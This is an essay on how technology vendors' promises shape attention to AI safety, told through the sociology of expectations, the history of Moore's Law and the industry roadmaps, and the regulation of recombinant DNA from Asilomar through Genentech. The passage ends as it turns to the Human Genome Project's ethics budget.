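# How Vendors' Technology Promises Shape Attention to AI Safety

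## Vendors, expectations and attention, explained through Moore's Law

A technology vendor is a company whose income depends on other people adopting the technology it describes. In artificial intelligence, the vendors are chip makers, cloud companies that rent out computing power, and developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, that train advanced models and sell access to them. Vendors routinely talk about the future, since a customer who builds a data centre or reorganises a business around a model is paying mostly for what the purchase will do later. Investors, scientists and governments hear the same claims and often act on them years before anyone can check them. The sociology of expectations studies the consequences. It is a branch of science and technology studies, the social study of how research and engineering get done, and for about thirty years its scholars have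 worked mostly on biotechnology, genomics and nanotechnology.

Vendors' promises can change how much attention people pay to AI safety, meaning work to prevent serious harm from AI systems, including loss of human control and catastrophic misuse. A vendor who promises a very powerful machine may alert legislators to its dangers earlier than they would otherwise have noticed them. The same promise may convince them that falling behind is the greater danger, or keep them busy with one hazard while another grows. These effects can occur whether or not the promise is true. For example, once a research council has committed its budget to a promised technology, that money is unavailable for other work, whether the technology arrives on time, late or never.

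### Three measures of attention

"Attention" is a loose word, but parts of it can be counted. Researchers' attention can be measured by the number of papers and theses on a technology's hazards, and by their share of all work on the technology. Resources are another measure, and include grants, company budgets, staff and, in AI, compute, the computing power that researchers need to train, study and run models. Regulators' and legislators' attention shows in hearings, bills, rules and inspection bodies, and in whom they appoint to those bodies.

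These measures don't always rise together. A funder can create a set-aside, a fixed share of a technology budget for studying hazards or ethics, and so raise spending even if no legislator discusses the subject. The number of safety papers can also rise while their share of the field falls. If a field publishes ten times as many papers as it did a decade ago but only five times as many on safety, the share on safety has halved. Someone could cite the count to show that safety is thriving, or the share to show that it is neglected. Both figures depend on whether safety includes work on biased hiring software and on tricks that make a chatbot give forbidden answers, or only work on the loss of human control.

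### Expectations, and how they act on the present

*A Sociology of Expectations* (Brown and Michael, 2003) proposed studying how people use pictures of the future in the present to raise money, line up partners and cope with uncertainty. This differs from the usual approach of treating statements about future technology as predictions and asking whether they will come true. The Expectations Network, which scholars from innovation studies, economics and sociology had set up in 2002, also studied expectations this way. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) gave the field its usual definition of an expectation as a representation, made in the present, of a future technological situation or capability. An expectation starts to matter socially once it circulates and other people act on it.

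The same statement can be an expectation and also a forecast, a lie or an advertisement, but each term describes a different aspect of it. A forecast is judged against the outcome, and one that is never published may be accurate without changing anything. A lie is a statement the speaker doesn't believe, whereas an expectation can influence people just as much when the speaker is sincere. An advertisement is aimed at buyers, while an expectation also reaches people who will never buy anything, such as a rival that speeds up its own programme, a student choosing a thesis topic, or an official drafting rules for a product that doesn't exist yet.

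Sociologists call expectations performative. The term goes back to the philosopher J. L. Austin, who noticed that some utterances carry out the act they name, as when a person promises by saying "I promise." A claim about next decade's chips works less directly. Nerlich (2017) explains that science and technology scholars use the term more loosely, to mean that portraying a future in a certain way prompts actions in the present, such as investments, that bring the future closer to the one portrayed. The classic illustration is the bank run that the sociologist Robert Merton described in 1948, in which depositors hear that a bank will fail, withdraw their savings, and so make it fail.

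Philosophers have complained about this stretching of Austin's term. *Performativity Untangled*, a 2026 preprint in the philosophy of science, quotes Uskali Mäki, who dismissed the departures from Austin as impoverished and "nothing but scientific regress". The complaint is fair when a writer calls a statement performative merely because it was influential. The term is worth using only when there is a causal chain in which someone heard the statement, acted differently because of it, and so moved the outcome toward or away from what it described. A warning of disaster is also an expectation, and a successful warning may be performative by preventing the disaster.

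A promise can also strongly influence people without coming true. Brown and Michael insist on distinguishing the representation of a future from its effects, and their case shows why. In the early 1990s, researchers and companies expected that surgeons would soon transplant pig organs into people. New gene transfer methods offered a way to give pig tissue features of the human immune system, so that a patient's body would not reject it within hours. One leading British company expected clinical trials in 1996, but they had still not happened when Brown and Michael interviewed researchers, surgeons and officials. Further immune barriers had emerged after the first, and the risk of animal diseases infecting patients was another obstacle.

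In one of those interviews, a government regulator recalled that whole-organ transplants had seemed imminent when officials set up the body that was to oversee the field. So they appointed a transplant surgeon ("he is there because it's about whole organs") but no neurologists or neurosurgeons, although animal cells might also have been used to treat the brain. This is one official's memory, and Brown and Michael call their fieldwork a small snapshot. Still, it is a clear case of an expectation redirecting regulators' attention. They still looked at hazards, but the expectation determined which ones they had the expertise to see, and the appointments stayed in place after the expectation had faded.

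### The promise–requirement cycle

The best-known account of how this happens is Harro van Lente's *Promising technology* (1993). Van Lente argued that people turn promises into requirements at several connected levels, one of which is a whole culture's faith in technology. His example at that level was the worldwide race for high-definition television.

Van Lente called the sequence the promise–requirement cycle. It begins with a diffuse promise that some line of work could solve a problem or open a market. If others accept the promise, they ask what it would take to fulfil it, and the answers become requirements, such as a material of a certain strength or a cost below a certain figure. The requirements justify protected space, which is money, staff and time that a funder shields from the usual demand for quick returns. A project team then works toward the requirements, and its backers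 judge the project by them. If the project meets enough of them, its leaders make a new promise, usually more specific, and the sequence repeats. If it falls short, funders may forgive the gap, lower the target or withdraw.

In a 1998 study, Van Lente and his colleague Arie Rip followed the cycle through membrane technology, the making of thin filters that separate liquids and gases. "Membrane technology" began as an umbrella term in researchers' promises to funders, and within some years it had become the name of a field with its own programmes, specialists and obligations.

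Something researchers may try thus becomes something they must deliver. The French innovation scholar Pierre-Benoît Joly, in *On the economics of techno-scientific promises*, describes a progression from a plurality of options to a promise, then to requirements, and finally to necessity. To get that far, a promise needs legitimacy, meaning a good reason for people to give up their other options. Promoters commonly appeal to progress, a moral duty to relieve suffering, or the urgency of moving before competitors leave no place for latecomers. A promise also needs credibility, which comes from the promoters' record and the support of specialists. It gains both when promoters can present the development as a fact of nature. Joly's example is Moore's Law, where the word "law" suggests that nobody can escape the future it describes, though people made it. In a later article, Joly and Le Renard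 (2021) add that promises coordinate many parties by leading them to prepare for the same future, which gives each a reason to believe the others will do their part.

The cycle has two opposing consequences for safety. When money and skill go into one promised path, others are neglected. Joly calls the neglected paths dead options, and a safer design may be among them. Hazards also stay off the list of requirements unless someone with influence adds them. But Joly also suggests that the wider the claims for an innovation, the stronger the story that opponents tell against it. If so, a vendor's sweeping promises would prompt people to ask more broadly what could go wrong. He does not test this suggestion, and the cases of biotechnology, nanotechnology and AI are a better guide to when it holds.

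### Moore's Law

Moore's Law shows the whole cycle in a single number. Gordon Moore had something to sell when he wrote an article for *Electronics* magazine in 1965, as director of research and development at Fairchild Semiconductor, a Californian chip maker. Mollick (2006), a history of the law, explains that integrated circuits, which put many components on one piece of silicon, then competed with circuits that workers wired together from separate parts. The industry believed it could build more complicated chips, but it was less clear whether anybody would find them worth buying.

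Moore argued from cost. Processing a wafer of silicon costs about the same however many components it carries, so each component gets cheaper as the maker adds more. Past a certain point, though, random flaws in the silicon spoil too many of the chips, and the cost per component rises again. The cost per component therefore follows a U-shaped curve, whose lowest point marks the most economical number of components per chip at that date. As manufacturing improved, that number rose. Using five data points, Moore found that it had doubled every year, and he expected this to continue for at least ten years, reaching 65,000 by 1975.

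The arithmetic is simple compounding. After *n* doublings a quantity has grown by a factor of 2ⁿ, and ten doublings multiply it by 1,024. A forecast of 65,000 components in 1975 therefore implies a starting point of about 64 in 1965. In 1975 Moore, by then president of Intel, slowed the rate to a doubling every two years. Twenty years at that pace again contain ten doublings, so a chip with 65,000 components would have a successor with about 67 million. Small changes in the doubling time make enormous differences over such a span:

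| Doubling time | Doublings in 20 years | Growth over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months (Moore, 1965) | 20 | about 1,050,000-fold |
| 18 months (the popular version) | 13.3 | about 10,300-fold |
| 24 months (Moore, 1975) | 10 | 1,024-fold |
| 26 months (memory chips, late 1970s to mid-1990s) | 9.2 | about 600-fold |

The last row comes from Mollick, who plotted 43 memory chips from five generations and found a doubling about every 26 months, a pace that accounted for 76 percent of the variation between them. Newspapers most often repeated the 18-month version, but none of the writers he spoke to could trace it to a source. Four versions whose predictions differ by a factor of more than a thousand have all been called Moore's Law. People kept revising the law to fit the data, and Mollick thinks this looseness partly explains its accuracy.

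In his 1975 revision, Moore predicted that growth in the number of components per chip would slow by about 1980. Clever circuit layout had contributed a large part of the growth so far, and he expected a new kind of memory, the charge-coupled device, to soon pack components so tightly that layout would have nothing left to add. Charge-coupled memories failed because natural background radiation caused errors in them, and the pace slowed almost at once, to roughly the doubling every two years that Moore had predicted. Component counts came out lower than he had forecast, but he looked prescient because he had announced a slower rate before the slowdown was visible.

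In 1977 Robert Noyce, who had founded Intel with Moore, presented the law to general readers in *Science* and *Scientific American*. He reused Moore's graph but didn't mention that Moore had plotted only chips near the limit of what factories could make, and had left out the years 1965 to 1968 because no product then came close. Noyce labelled the same points as circuit complexity, which suggested almost twenty years of unbroken growth. He was also the first to print the phrase "Moore's law" in a general publication, though Moore credited Carver Mead of the California Institute of Technology with inventing it.

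Historians disagree about how deliberate this was. Moore told Mollick in 2005 that in 1975 he did not think anybody was planning a business around his prediction or paying it any attention. According to Christophe Lécuyer's *Driving Semiconductor Innovation* (2020), Moore designed the law as a tool for driving innovation inside Fairchild and Intel, selling their chips and beating other manufacturers, and he and his closest associates promoted it heavily. The two accounts are partly compatible, because a company can plan by a rule and use it to sell products long before its competitors and suppliers adopt it. Where they conflict, Lécuyer's explains more, because Moore was recalling events from thirty years earlier and because a chip maker had a strong practical reason to want others to believe his prediction.

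The reason was that Intel could not shrink its circuits alone. It needed other companies to develop the optics, chemicals and machines for each new generation, and those companies needed years of notice. If a lens maker aimed for 1990 and a chemical supplier for 1993, the lens maker would have wasted its money. According to Lécuyer, Moore and his associates also helped to establish the industry's technology roadmaps. The American roadmap dates from 1992 and became international at the end of that decade.

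The roadmaps turned the promise into a requirement. Committees of engineers took the expected pace as given and worked backwards, filling tables with the line widths, material purities and tolerances that factories would need in each coming year. They coloured the cells according to whether anyone knew how to meet the figure, with red meaning that no manufacturable solution was known. A university group or an equipment firm could see from a dated red cell what to work on and by when, and could cite it when seeking funding. Van Lente and Rip, in another 1998 analysis, call such expectations prospective structures, meaning arrangements that do not exist yet but have positions in them that people hurry to fill. The historian Cyrus Mody, in *The Long Arm of Moore's Law* (2017), follows the influence into American universities, where the chip industry's needs changed how scientists organised their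 research and which subjects they took up. AI developers would later plan in a somewhat similar way by using scaling laws, which describe regular improvements in models with size and compute.

Even the chip industry paid attention to hazards when someone wrote them into the tables of its international roadmap. The roadmap's chapter on environment, safety and health covered the chemicals, water and emissions of chip factories. No chapter covered what people might do with a thousand times more computing power.

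Fear of falling behind kept companies to the schedule, and Mollick dates the start of this pressure to Japanese competition in memory chips. Between 1976 and 1979, Japan's trade ministry brought five electronics companies together for joint research on advanced chips and paid a quarter of a billion dollars, 40 percent of the cost. American manufacturers tried to prepare for the generation after next while designing the 64K memory chip, and ran into delays. Japanese companies improved their existing 16K designs and reached the market almost two years earlier. Since the cost of a memory chip falls steeply with volume, the first companies to market could cut prices while latecomers were still paying for their first production runs. By 1983, Japanese firms held three-quarters of the world market for these memories. A firm could therefore lose its place by reaching too far ahead of the schedule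 as well as by falling behind it.

The industry published the last international roadmap around 2016. Heat had been limiting chips since the mid-2000s, each new factory cost billions of dollars more than the one before, and only a handful of companies could still compete at the smallest sizes. Several dozen firms that depend on one another have much to gain from a common calendar, but four or five can negotiate with their suppliers directly.

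### Who believes a promise

The people most certain of a technology's promises tend to be those who are committed to it but do not produce the knowledge behind it, such as programme managers and users. The sociologist Donald MacKenzie found this pattern when he studied how engineers and officials judged the accuracy of nuclear missiles. Those who run the tests are cautious because they know how much judgement goes into a result. Critics and people committed to a rival technology are doubtful for their own reasons. On a graph of uncertainty against distance from where the knowledge is produced, the managers and users fall in a dip between these two groups, which MacKenzie called the certainty trough.

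Brown and Michael found much the same in the interviews about animal organs. They also found, importantly for vendors, that scientists who were cautious in private often made very confident claims in public. They explain that the same scientist can produce uncertain results as a researcher and then, as an entrepreneur, use those results to attract investment, which moves the scientist into the trough. They don't think this switch is necessarily hypocritical, but they do see a problem of accountability, because an entrepreneur can gain immediately from a rising share price, while investors, patients and policymakers bear the consequences if the promise fails years later.

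The trough also changes with time. As obstacles accumulated, fewer people remained certain about animal organs, yet some of those who had been disappointed were ready to believe in stem cells. A kidney surgeon thought stem cells would face smaller biological obstacles, while a biotechnology researcher at the Roslin Institute in Edinburgh, who was closer to the laboratory work, expected the same ones. Legislators will therefore hear more certainty if they call executives and enthusiastic customers to a hearing than if they call the people who run the experiments. This applies to assurances of safety as much as to promises of benefit.

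Industry analysts make money by shaping expectations about technology. In *The business of expectations* (2010), Neil Pollock and Robin Williams studied the analysts who advise businesses on what technology to buy, above all the American firm Gartner, and called them promissory organisations. Analysts name new product categories, estimate how big a market will become and rank the vendors in it. Their clients use the results to decide what to buy and when, and vendors quote the same figures to their investors. An analyst's market estimate helps vendors in a way their own estimates cannot, because it seems to come from somebody with nothing to sell, although the analyst is selling the estimate.

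Gartner introduced its most famous product, the hype cycle, in 1995 as a curve in five phases. A new technology triggers interest, and expectations climb to an inflated peak, then collapse into a trough of disillusionment. As users learn what the technology is good for, expectations rise again along a gentle slope to a plateau of productive use. Gartner places technologies on the curve each year, and van Lente, Spitters and Peine note in *Comparing technological hype cycles* that consultancies offer such models to help clients time their strategic investments. A reader who trusts the curve may conclude that worry about a hyped technology is premature, because the hype will fade and the sensible uses will remain.

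The evidence for Gartner's hype cycle as a general pattern is poor. Van Lente and his co-authors compared internet telephony, gene therapy and high-temperature superconductivity, and found that expectations rose and fell very differently in the three. In a 2016 review, Ozgur Dedehayir and Martin Steinert looked for the curve in Gartner's own reports and found inconsistencies that undermine it. Moore's Law also fits the pattern poorly, since expectations about chips stayed high for four decades with little or no trough. Brown and Michael had already identified a deeper flaw in accounts that run from early optimism to later obstruction. People treat high expectations as the sign that a technology is young, then explain those expectations by its youth. Nobody can test such a model without a way to date a technology's progress that does not rely on what people say about it.

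### Did belief make Moore's Law come true?

A sceptic can accept all this history and still deny that belief in Moore's Law caused chips to improve. Perhaps they improved because smaller components were cheaper and customers wanted them, and any competent industry would have made the same progress at about the same speed. Moore's prediction would then have had no more effect on chips than an astronomer's prediction has on an eclipse. Mollick supplies some of the best evidence for this view. The last point on Moore's 1965 graph was a device that Fairchild was still developing, and the 1975 revision drew on inside knowledge of products a year or two from market. Some of his accuracy therefore came from ordinary forecasting, based on what he knew engineers were already developing.

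The order of events can help show whether belief in Moore's Law produced the pace of improvement in chips. If it did, the pace should have settled after people began to plan by the law. MacKenzie and Yuval Millo found a comparable order in finance. When the Chicago options exchange opened in 1973, the Black–Scholes formula for pricing options matched actual prices poorly. The match became close over the following years, as traders adopted the formula, and loosened again after the crash of 1987. The order of events in chips gives less support to belief as the cause. Memory chips were already improving at about the 26-month pace in the late 1970s, when by Moore's account hardly anyone planned by his law, and Mollick finds that the industry's pace and the law were closely identified with each other only by the mid-1980s. Falling costs and a Japanese competitor are enough to explain the fight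 over the 64K chip without any belief in a law.

A second test is whether the industry increased its effort as progress got harder. If it was following a natural trend, progress should have slowed, whereas an industry chasing a target would have spent more to stay on schedule. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the doubling took more than eighteen times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. That looks like an industry working to a deadline, but strong demand for better chips would also have paid for the extra researchers. The best additional evidence would be supplier budgets and board papers that give the roadmap's date as the reason for starting a project early. The end of the roadmaps is weak evidence of their effect, because the industry gave them up when the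 pace was already faltering.

On this evidence, competition and cheap components set the pace, and the shared expectation later helped maintain it, when dozens of suppliers had to be ready in the same year. How much the expectation added is still uncertain. Its effect on research agendas is clearer, because laboratories and funders took their problems from the roadmap's tables whether or not the doubling would have happened anyway.

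The same tests apply to attention to danger. If legislators take up a hazard in the weeks after a vendor's announcement, before anybody outside the company has used the product, the announcement is the likely cause. If they take it up after an accident, or after independent researchers have demonstrated the danger, the announcement is a much less likely cause. The cause is hardest to identify when the vendor itself produces the demonstration of danger and publishes it in the same week as the product and the promise.

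## Biotechnology: promised drugs and the hazards of gene splicing, 1973–1990

Molecular biologists had almost nothing to sell when they first warned about gene splicing. The technique, also called recombinant DNA, joins DNA from different organisms. Researchers cut DNA with an enzyme that leaves "sticky" ends, which pair with the ends of other DNA cut by the same enzyme. This lets them insert a foreign gene into a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy as they divide, and put the plasmid into a bacterium. Herbert Boyer of the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) and Stanley Cohen of Stanford showed in 1973 that this worked. The technique might let bacteria make human hormones cheaply, but bacteria given a toxin gene might make people ill.

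### The scientists' warning

Donald Fredrickson (1991), in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*, traces the dispute to 1971. Fredrickson directed the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during most of the controversy. Paul Berg, a Stanford biochemist, was preparing to splice DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, and insert it into *Escherichia coli*, a common laboratory bacterium that also lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory in New York, telephoned Berg to object, and Berg postponed putting the DNA into the bacterium. SV40 already had a bad reputation because it had contaminated some early polio vaccine, although by 1973 researchers had found no sign of extra cancers among the several million people who received that vaccine.

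In June 1973 Boyer told a conference that he and Cohen had joined two plasmids carrying resistance to different antibiotics. Alarmed participants voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences for a study, and the Academy turned to Berg. In July 1974 his committee called on scientists worldwide to defer experiments that would give bacteria new antibiotic resistance or toxins, or that would splice in DNA from animal viruses. Many scientists doubted the danger or disliked the manner of the announcement, but Berg (1995) recalled that all of them observed the moratorium.

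About 150 molecular biologists then met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast, to decide how work could resume. The organisers had asked speakers to play down the promised benefits, and David Baltimore, who opened the meeting, told participants that discussing the hazards was more important. One panel began its report with the benefits anyway. On the third evening, lawyers described the damages an injured worker might claim, and one suggested that the Secretary of Labor might end up with authority over laboratories. According to Fredrickson, this made the scientists more determined to show that they could settle the matter themselves. The next day they agreed to resume work under safeguards, though four or five people raised their hands against the statement. One was James Watson, the co-discoverer of DNA's structure, who had signed the 1974 call.

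The historian Susan Wright argues in *Molecular Politics* that, by treating gene splicing as a technical problem, the meeting's participants established that biomedical researchers should be at the centre of decisions about it, which suited elite scientists and industry. The scientists clearly played a part in this. Berg chose the guests, and participants never formally discussed an open letter from the activist group Science for the People asking for public participation. Senator Edward Kennedy complained afterwards that the scientists were making public policy in private. Industry's part is harder to see at this date, since only about half a dozen participants came from companies or their institutes, including Merck, Roche and General Electric.

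The NIH adopted the Asilomar statement as interim rules almost immediately and issued full guidelines in mid-1976. The guidelines combined two scales, described in the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*. Physical containment ran from P1, ordinary good practice, to P4, which required airlocks, protective clothing and an exit shower. Biological containment had three levels. EK1 used the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, K-12. EK2 used a strain so weakened that only about one cell in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory. EK3 also required researchers to test the bacteria by feeding them to animals. Laboratories had to use higher levels of containment for foreign DNA that seemed more dangerous.

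### The bills that never passed

The guidelines bound only researchers who took federal money, so a drug company could legally ignore them. Legislators became involved partly because of this gap and partly because of local anger, above all in Cambridge, Massachusetts, where the city council imposed a moratorium in the summer of 1976 that lasted seven months. In *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 paper for a presidential bioethics commission, Robert Cook-Deegan counts sixteen bills in Congress over a few years. In the spring of 1977 people in Washington thought a law was inevitable and argued only about its contents.

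Scientists feared Kennedy's bill most. According to Fields's *Scientists Fight Senate DNA Bill*, it would have created a national commission of eleven members, six of them non-biologists. In the House of Representatives, Paul Rogers proposed extending the NIH rules to everybody and letting them override stricter local ones. In June 1977, 137 participants at the annual conference that had raised the alarm four years earlier signed a letter to Congress opposing Kennedy's bill.

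Chira's *Red Tape and DNA*, published in Harvard's student newspaper in June 1978, reports that Harvard wanted a federal law on gene splicing, provided that it overrode city councils like the one in Cambridge. Harvard and two other universities formed a lobby called Friends of DNA, which sent a newsletter to about 75 universities, and the chairman of a House committee asked a Harvard lobbyist to draft a bill. Kennedy defended the right of towns to set stricter rules. The House committee approved a bill with the override in March 1978, but by June Senate aides were saying that Kennedy had lost enthusiasm for his own bill. Neither bill became law.

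The deadlock over local rules and the scientists' lobbying explain much of the bills' failure. Drug companies also testified, but none had yet made a medicine by gene splicing. The bills were already in trouble when a company founded by one of the technique's inventors promised such medicines.

### Somatostatin, insulin and the share offering

Boyer and Robert Swanson, a young venture capitalist, started Genentech in 1976. For its first demonstration the company chose somatostatin, a hormone of only fourteen amino acids, because it was small enough to make easily. Under a contract, Genentech paid a team led by Keiichi Itakura and Arthur Riggs, at the City of Hope medical centre near Los Angeles, to build the gene from chemicals instead of extracting it from human cells. The team attached it to a bacterial gene, so that the bacterium made the hormone as the tail of a larger, inactive protein,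 with the amino acid methionine at the joint. Cyanogen bromide cuts proteins at methionine, and since somatostatin contains none, the hormone came away whole. Itakura and Riggs's patent filing, *Plasmid for transforming bacterial host to render it capable of polypeptide expression*, claimed the method for mammalian hormones and other proteins generally.

In November 1977, before the result had appeared in a journal, the Academy's president, Philip Handler, praised it to a Senate subcommittee chaired by Adlai Stevenson III. The senators had come to discuss a breach of NIH rules. Earlier that year, a UCSF researcher had cloned the rat insulin gene in a plasmid that the NIH had not yet certified. The laboratory destroyed the bacteria, repeated the work with a permitted plasmid and announced its success at a press conference in May without mentioning the breach, which a reporter for *Science*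 revealed in September. Cook-Deegan notes that the forbidden plasmid was technically the safer of the two. The scientific success did not sway Stevenson, who warned Boyer and a UCSF colleague that if regulation followed, they would be responsible for bringing it on their peers.

Opponents of the bills still found somatostatin useful. Signers of the 1974 warning drafted a statement against legislation, in which they called their earlier fears exaggerated. They pointed to more than 250 investigations without any sign of harm and described the isolation of genes for insulin, growth hormone and somatostatin as "realities, not predictions". They were now using safety and benefit together to argue for leaving researchers alone.

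Genentech and City of Hope announced in September 1978 that bacteria had made human insulin. Eli Lilly, the largest American seller of insulin from pigs and cattle, had agreed to develop it. The public justification was that the supply of animal glands would not keep up with the growing number of diabetics. In the record of a 1977 House hearing, *Science Policy Implications of DNA Recombinant Molecule Research*, critics had disputed the need for it, arguing that pig insulin differs from human insulin by one amino acid and that most patients do well on it. Under the NIH rules, a rival Harvard group working with natural human DNA had to take its experiment to a high-containment laboratory at Porton Down, the British military research site, while Genentech could work under lighter restrictions because its genes were synthetic. American regulators approved the bacterial insulin in 1982. Genentech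 and Lilly had quickly delivered the drug they promised, although for most patients the gain over purified pig insulin was small.

Investors bought Genentech shares before the approval, when the company had no drug on the market. On 14 October 1980 Genentech offered a million shares at $35 each. The price reached $88 within an hour and closed at $71.25, a little over twice the offering price. Genentech received about $35 million before fees, and the first-day gain went to those who had obtained shares at $35. Other biologists, universities and venture capitalists saw how much investors could pay for a promised medicine years before a patient took it.

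### Why the controls fell away

The NIH first substantially relaxed the Asilomar rules at the end of 1978. In a foreword to Fredrickson's memoir, the ethicist LeRoy Walters, who later served on the NIH's Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee, writes that the NIH relaxed them much faster in the early 1980s. By about 1982, little oversight of ordinary laboratory work remained, and the NIH had left most of it to local institutions. Some of the Asilomar organisers supported abolishing the advisory committee they had asked for.

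The simplest explanation is that the hazards had turned out smaller than people feared. K-12 had lived in laboratories for half a century and could no longer establish itself in a human gut. Infectious disease specialists meeting in Falmouth, Massachusetts, in June 1977 concluded that adding foreign DNA would not turn K-12 into an epidemic strain. An NIH team later inserted the DNA of polyoma, a virus that causes tumours in mice, into K-12. They gave the living bacteria to mice, and the mice did not become infected.

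The order of events supports this explanation for the scientists themselves. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, had supported the 1974 call in a sixteen-page memorandum and stopped some of his own experiments. By April 1977 he was urging the NIH to loosen its rules, and Berg and Cohen had also concluded that they had overstated the danger, according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, a Reason magazine article hostile to regulation. That was months before somatostatin and more than three years before Genentech's share offering. Researchers did have another motive, since the rules slowed their work, but vendors' promises cannot have caused this change of mind because they came after it.

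Wright accepts that new evidence appeared but denies that it dictated the policy, because much remained uncertain. In a 1986 article she compared the discussions at Falmouth with public reports of the results. The chairman reported unanimous agreement that K-12 could not become an epidemic strain, but participants had been less sure whether it might pass plasmids to hardier bacteria or make a harmful protein in the human gut. The polyoma results appeared in print only in 1979, after the first major relaxation of the rules. In 1978 Jonathan King, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, complained that the NIH had no risk-assessment programme and was weakening its rules without scientific criteria.

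Wright's comparison with Britain is her strongest evidence. British officials had access to the same research, but their advisory group included trade unionists who represented laboratory workers, and British policy differed from American policy between 1976 and 1978. After 1978, as ministers and companies worried about international competition, British policy converged with American policy. The early difference shows that the committee's membership mattered. The convergence is less decisive, because the evidence about K-12 had also grown stronger by then.

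These facts suggest that evidence explains why most biologists stopped fearing a laboratory epidemic and accounts for much of the relaxation of the rules covering K-12. It does not explain why questions that no experiment had settled, such as who should decide or whether private companies should obey binding rules, dropped off the agenda at the same time. Commercial promise and fear of foreign competition explain that better. Scientists had asked for the NIH committee in order to contain a hazard, but from about 1980 it reviewed plans for large-scale production that Genentech and Lilly submitted voluntarily. Fredrickson looked back with satisfaction on how it had helped to prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory.

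### The promise against the record

By the 1990s governments were planning health, education and regional policy around a "biotech revolution". *The myth of the biotech revolution* (Nightingale and Martin, 2004) found that, by several measures, output in medicinal biotechnology had not kept pace with research spending. It concluded that biotechnology was spreading slowly and in small steps, as earlier technologies had. A longer article with the same main title (Hopkins, Martin and colleagues, 2007) extended the assessment to clinical practice and the organisation of the industry and reached the same conclusion.

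The drug industry as a whole shows a similar pattern. According to its trade association, American pharmaceutical companies' research spending rose from $1.5 billion in 1980 to $22.4 billion in 2000, roughly a sevenfold increase after inflation. The Food and Drug Administration approved 27 wholly new drugs in 1981 and 27 in 2000, though the number varied in between. The comparison is crude because it covers all drugs, and because a drug can take more than ten years to reach approval, so some of the spending paid for drugs approved later.

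Defenders of the industry used a different measure, research spending per new drug. A contributor to GEN (2007), a biotechnology trade magazine, cited figures from Gary Pisano of Harvard Business School showing that this spending fell at public biotech companies from $2.0 billion in 1985 to $1.2 billion in 2004, in constant dollars. That is a real improvement, but in 1985 the companies were young and had launched hardly any drugs, which makes the early cost per drug look very high. Nightingale and Martin argue only that governments planned for a speed and scale of change that never came, and do not deny that the medicines work. Elsewhere they warn that such expectations distort priorities and draw effort away from preventing disease with existing knowledge.

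Nik Brown (2003), in *Hope Against Hype*, asks who is harmed when a promise fails. He and Mike Michael, with whom he wrote about animal organ transplants, held discussion groups with patients, including people with Parkinson's disease. One remembered friends telling him of breakthroughs that he never heard about again. Another thought researchers should keep announcements out of the general press until a treatment was 12 to 18 months from use. Iceland's government encouraged its citizens to buy shares in deCODE, a company that was to search the nation's genetic records for new drugs. After the company's listing, the shares fell to less than a tenth of their original value.

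Brown thinks the swing from hope to disappointment is nearly inevitable. In his account, a new field has no record, so its advocates must exaggerate to attract money and allies. As problems accumulate, they need stronger claims to keep those allies, until support collapses and the hopeful move on to another field. He saw this in the organ transplants, where the Swiss drug company Novartis abruptly withdrew its money from the British firm Imutran. Brown also thinks nobody can separate hype from a technology's real worth, because that worth depends on what people expect. This is true of a company's share price but too strong for claims that include a date or a quantity, which is why Nightingale and Martin could test some of them.

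Brown observes that regulators usually permit a risk in return for an expected benefit, so exaggerating the benefit leads them to permit more risk. A member of the British body that oversaw animal organ transplants told him that experimenters underplayed the harm to monkeys and grossly overestimated the benefits. Brown, like Joly, also thinks that sweeping promises feed fears about a technology. The history of gene splicing gives this second claim mixed support. Protesters at the Academy in March 1977 sang "We shall not be cloned", but as the commercial promises grew over the next five years, the federal government loosened its controls on laboratory work.

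### Money and oversight after 1980

In the 1970s the NIH and the National Science Foundation paid for most recombinant DNA research, and the NIH could enforce its guidelines by threatening to withhold grants. That power weakened as companies invested in the field. Between 1986 and 1995, federal spending on health research of all kinds rose from $6.8 billion to $13.4 billion, while industry's rose from $6.2 billion to $18.6 billion, so the government's share of the combined total fell from 52 percent to 42 percent.

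Nobody set aside funds to address the hazards. The NIH paid for particular tests, and laboratories paid for containment, an expense some scientists had resented even before gene splicing. At a 1973 meeting on tumour viruses, a Yale researcher argued that safety costs would reduce the number of grants, and that five or ten deaths might be a small loss in return for controlling cancer. Watson disagreed and said that the National Cancer Institute should pay for safety or declare the viruses harmless. The NIH office that ran the guidelines was so short of staff that it often announced its decisions by telephone, which contributed to the confusion at UCSF. Walters estimates that all the caution since Asilomar delayed research by two or three years at most.

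In 1980 regulators again turned their attention to genetic engineering, this time to its use in patients. In June the Supreme Court allowed a patent on a living bacterium developed by a General Electric scientist who had attended Asilomar. Leaders of the main Protestant, Catholic and Jewish organisations, whose concerns included the patent ruling, wrote to President Carter that no government body adequately controlled genetic engineering. In July Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles, put recombinant DNA into two patients with an inherited blood disease, one in Israel and one in Italy, without the required approval. The NIH penalised him, and a presidential commission took up the religious leaders' letter. By 1985 the NIH committee had drawn up more than a hundred questions for anyone proposing to put genes into people. A main item on the committee's agenda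 in February 1990 was an experiment that would insert a marker gene into cancer patients.

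## Genomics: an ethics budget and a sequencing-machine maker, 1988–2011

In 1973 James Watson told a meeting that the National Cancer Institute should pay for the safety of tumour-virus research. By 1988 he was directing the NIH's part of the Human Genome Project, a public effort to read the three billion chemical letters of human DNA. Its planners expected it to take 15 years and cost about $3 billion. At a press conference on 1 October that year, he announced in answer to a reporter's question that he would spend 3 to 5 percent of his budget on studying the project's effects on society.

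Juengst, who ran the resulting programme from 1990 to 1994, recalls in *Self-Critical Federal Science?* (1996) that Watson made the decision alone. Both official studies that preceded the project had discussed genetic discrimination, and witnesses had raised it in Congress, but nobody had suggested that the project itself should pay for the work. The congressional subcommittee that funded the NIH was as surprised as the biologists.

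### A fixed share for ethics

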